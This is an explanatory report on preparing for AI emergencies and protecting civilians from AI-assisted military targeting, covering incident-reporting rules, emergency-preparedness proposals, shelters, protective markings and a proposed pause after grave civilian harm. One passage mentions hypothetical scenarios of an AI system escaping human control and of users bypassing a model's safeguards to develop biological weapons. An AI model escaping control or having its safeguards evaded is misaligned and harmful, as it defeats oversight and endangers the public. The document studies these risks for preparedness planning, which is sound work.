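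If such a system causes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, the maker must report it within two days. Engineers eventually restore power after nearly every blackout, so a 12-hour one might not count as irreversible. The maker would still have to report it under other provisions if it caused a death, a serious injury or serious damage to property. Driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval laws, and the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

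### Proposals for AI emergencies

Governments have plans for crises of any kind. The UK government's *The Little Amber Book* summarises a crisis structure it calls "risk-agnostic". Since about 2024, some researchers have argued that AI also needs its own arrangements.

In an early proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the American government would detect and respond to three hypothetical national emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Their ten recommendations included hotlines staffed by experts, inspectors inside AI companies, an emergency unit, regular drills, and plans with triggers agreed in advance. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. In November 2025 the think tank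 CNAS (2025) was still urging contingency plans and stronger links between the agencies that would have to respond.

Agreeing in advance on what triggers an emergency response seems to help. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants without agreed triggers spent time debating what was happening when they should have been responding. Triggers based on consequences avoid much of that debate. A city could activate its plan when two hospitals are on generators or 20 vehicles are blocking ambulance routes, and determine the cause later.

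Jackson's 2026 proposals concern smaller and more frequent incidents, which he calls "normal AI accidents" after Perrow. He gives much of the work to local government and infrastructure companies. Firefighters are allowed to cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson asks whether anyone can order a data centre to shut down because a program inside it seems to be disrupting the grid. Most cities probably haven't considered this. The same data centre may also run a hospital's records system. Jackson thinks officials might not be able to work out what to switch off in time unless they and local companies have prepared for it. He also wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's system without stopping the rest.

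His case for preparation is partly economic. He argues that countries that contain accidents cheaply will keep more of AI's benefits, even if they adopt it later than others. He illustrates this with invented benefits and costs, so the example shows only what could happen. Much of the equipment would also be useful in other emergencies. Generators, for example, can supply power after a storm.

### Civilians in war

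A family near a possible target can't join the planning team or call the operator. It doesn't know which buildings are on the target list, and software may have cut the time between listing a building and attacking it from weeks to hours. The family is left mostly with protection that works no matter who or what chose the target.

Shelters are the first priority. Israel has required reinforced rooms in new homes since the early 1990s because people often have too little time to go anywhere else. With 90 seconds of warning, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 135 metres, or less if they are carrying a child down the stairs. A drone that is already overhead may give no warning at all, and the attacker's legal duty to warn has exceptions. A shelter also doesn't help if the attacker mistakes it for a military target. In February 1991, American planners mistook the Amiriyah shelter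 in Baghdad for a military command post, and two bombs killed about 400 civilians by Iraq's count.

The laws of war provide special signs for some places. A red cross or red crescent marks medical services, a blue and white shield marks cultural property, and three orange circles mark dams and nuclear power stations. Ordinary schools have no special sign. Aid groups also send the coordinates of hospitals and convoys to the warring parties.

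Notification works only if the information reaches the person about to fire. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The charity had sent its coordinates to American forces days before, but the crew, who were looking for another building, had taken off early without the list of protected sites. The analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the people choosing targets either.

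Marking a civilian site or sharing its coordinates doesn't protect it from an attacker who doesn't care about hitting civilians. People sheltering in a theatre in Mariupol in March 2022 wrote "children" in Russian in huge letters on the ground outside, and an air strike destroyed the building anyway. In Syria, some medical groups stopped sharing their locations because they feared that bombers were using the information to find them.

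Automated targeting may slightly strengthen the case for making civilian sites visible. If software checks targets against public maps, an up-to-date entry for a school can help the software recognize it. Updating the entry takes little effort, but it helps only if the attacker runs the check. Headteachers facing an enemy that targets schools have good reason to keep theirs off the map.

Recording civilian harm can only help later, and it may not help at all. NATO forces in Afghanistan set up a unit in 2008 to record civilian casualties and study how they happened. By the UN's count, international and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008 and 440 in 2010, although the fighting had intensified. Commanders also restricted air strikes in that period, so the tracking explains only part of the decline. Families can help by keeping photographs and weapon fragments and noting times,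 where it is safe to do so, which may support a claim for compensation. But an army can learn from these records only if its staff read them, and the Pentagon has cut most of the staff who did this work.

### A pause after grave harm

In the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) proposes that Congress require three responses to credible evidence of grave civilian harm from a military AI system: a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of its data and of how people approved the strike, and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, some of which halt new releases once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps to develop targets, but it contains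 no automatic pause. The ICRC has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its safety or lawfulness.

A pause would have come too late for the children in Minab, who died on the first day, but it might have protected others. Hudson cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and only about 1,000 of them took place in the first 24 hours. Aviation shows the danger of waiting. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, but regulators let the model keep flying until a second crash involving the same faulty system killed 157 more the following March.

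War makes the rule harder to apply. Airlines can use other aircraft, while an army that loses its targeting software may keep bombing from the same outdated database with less help. An enemy could also fake evidence of a massacre, or put civilians in the way of an attack, to get the software switched off. The proposal doesn't define "grave" or "credible", and commanders with troops in danger will put pressure on whoever decides. Hudson limits the suspension to comparable missions and says it would not treat every civilian death as proof of a crime. This answers some of these objections, but the army may still bomb from the outdated database.

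A narrower pause would deal with that problem better. After a strike like Minab, commanders could suspend all planned attacks on fixed sites whose records nobody had checked against a recent, independent source, whether or not AI had suggested the attack. Air defence and troops under fire could carry on. An enemy would gain little by triggering such a pause, because most of the real bases would be back on the target list within days.
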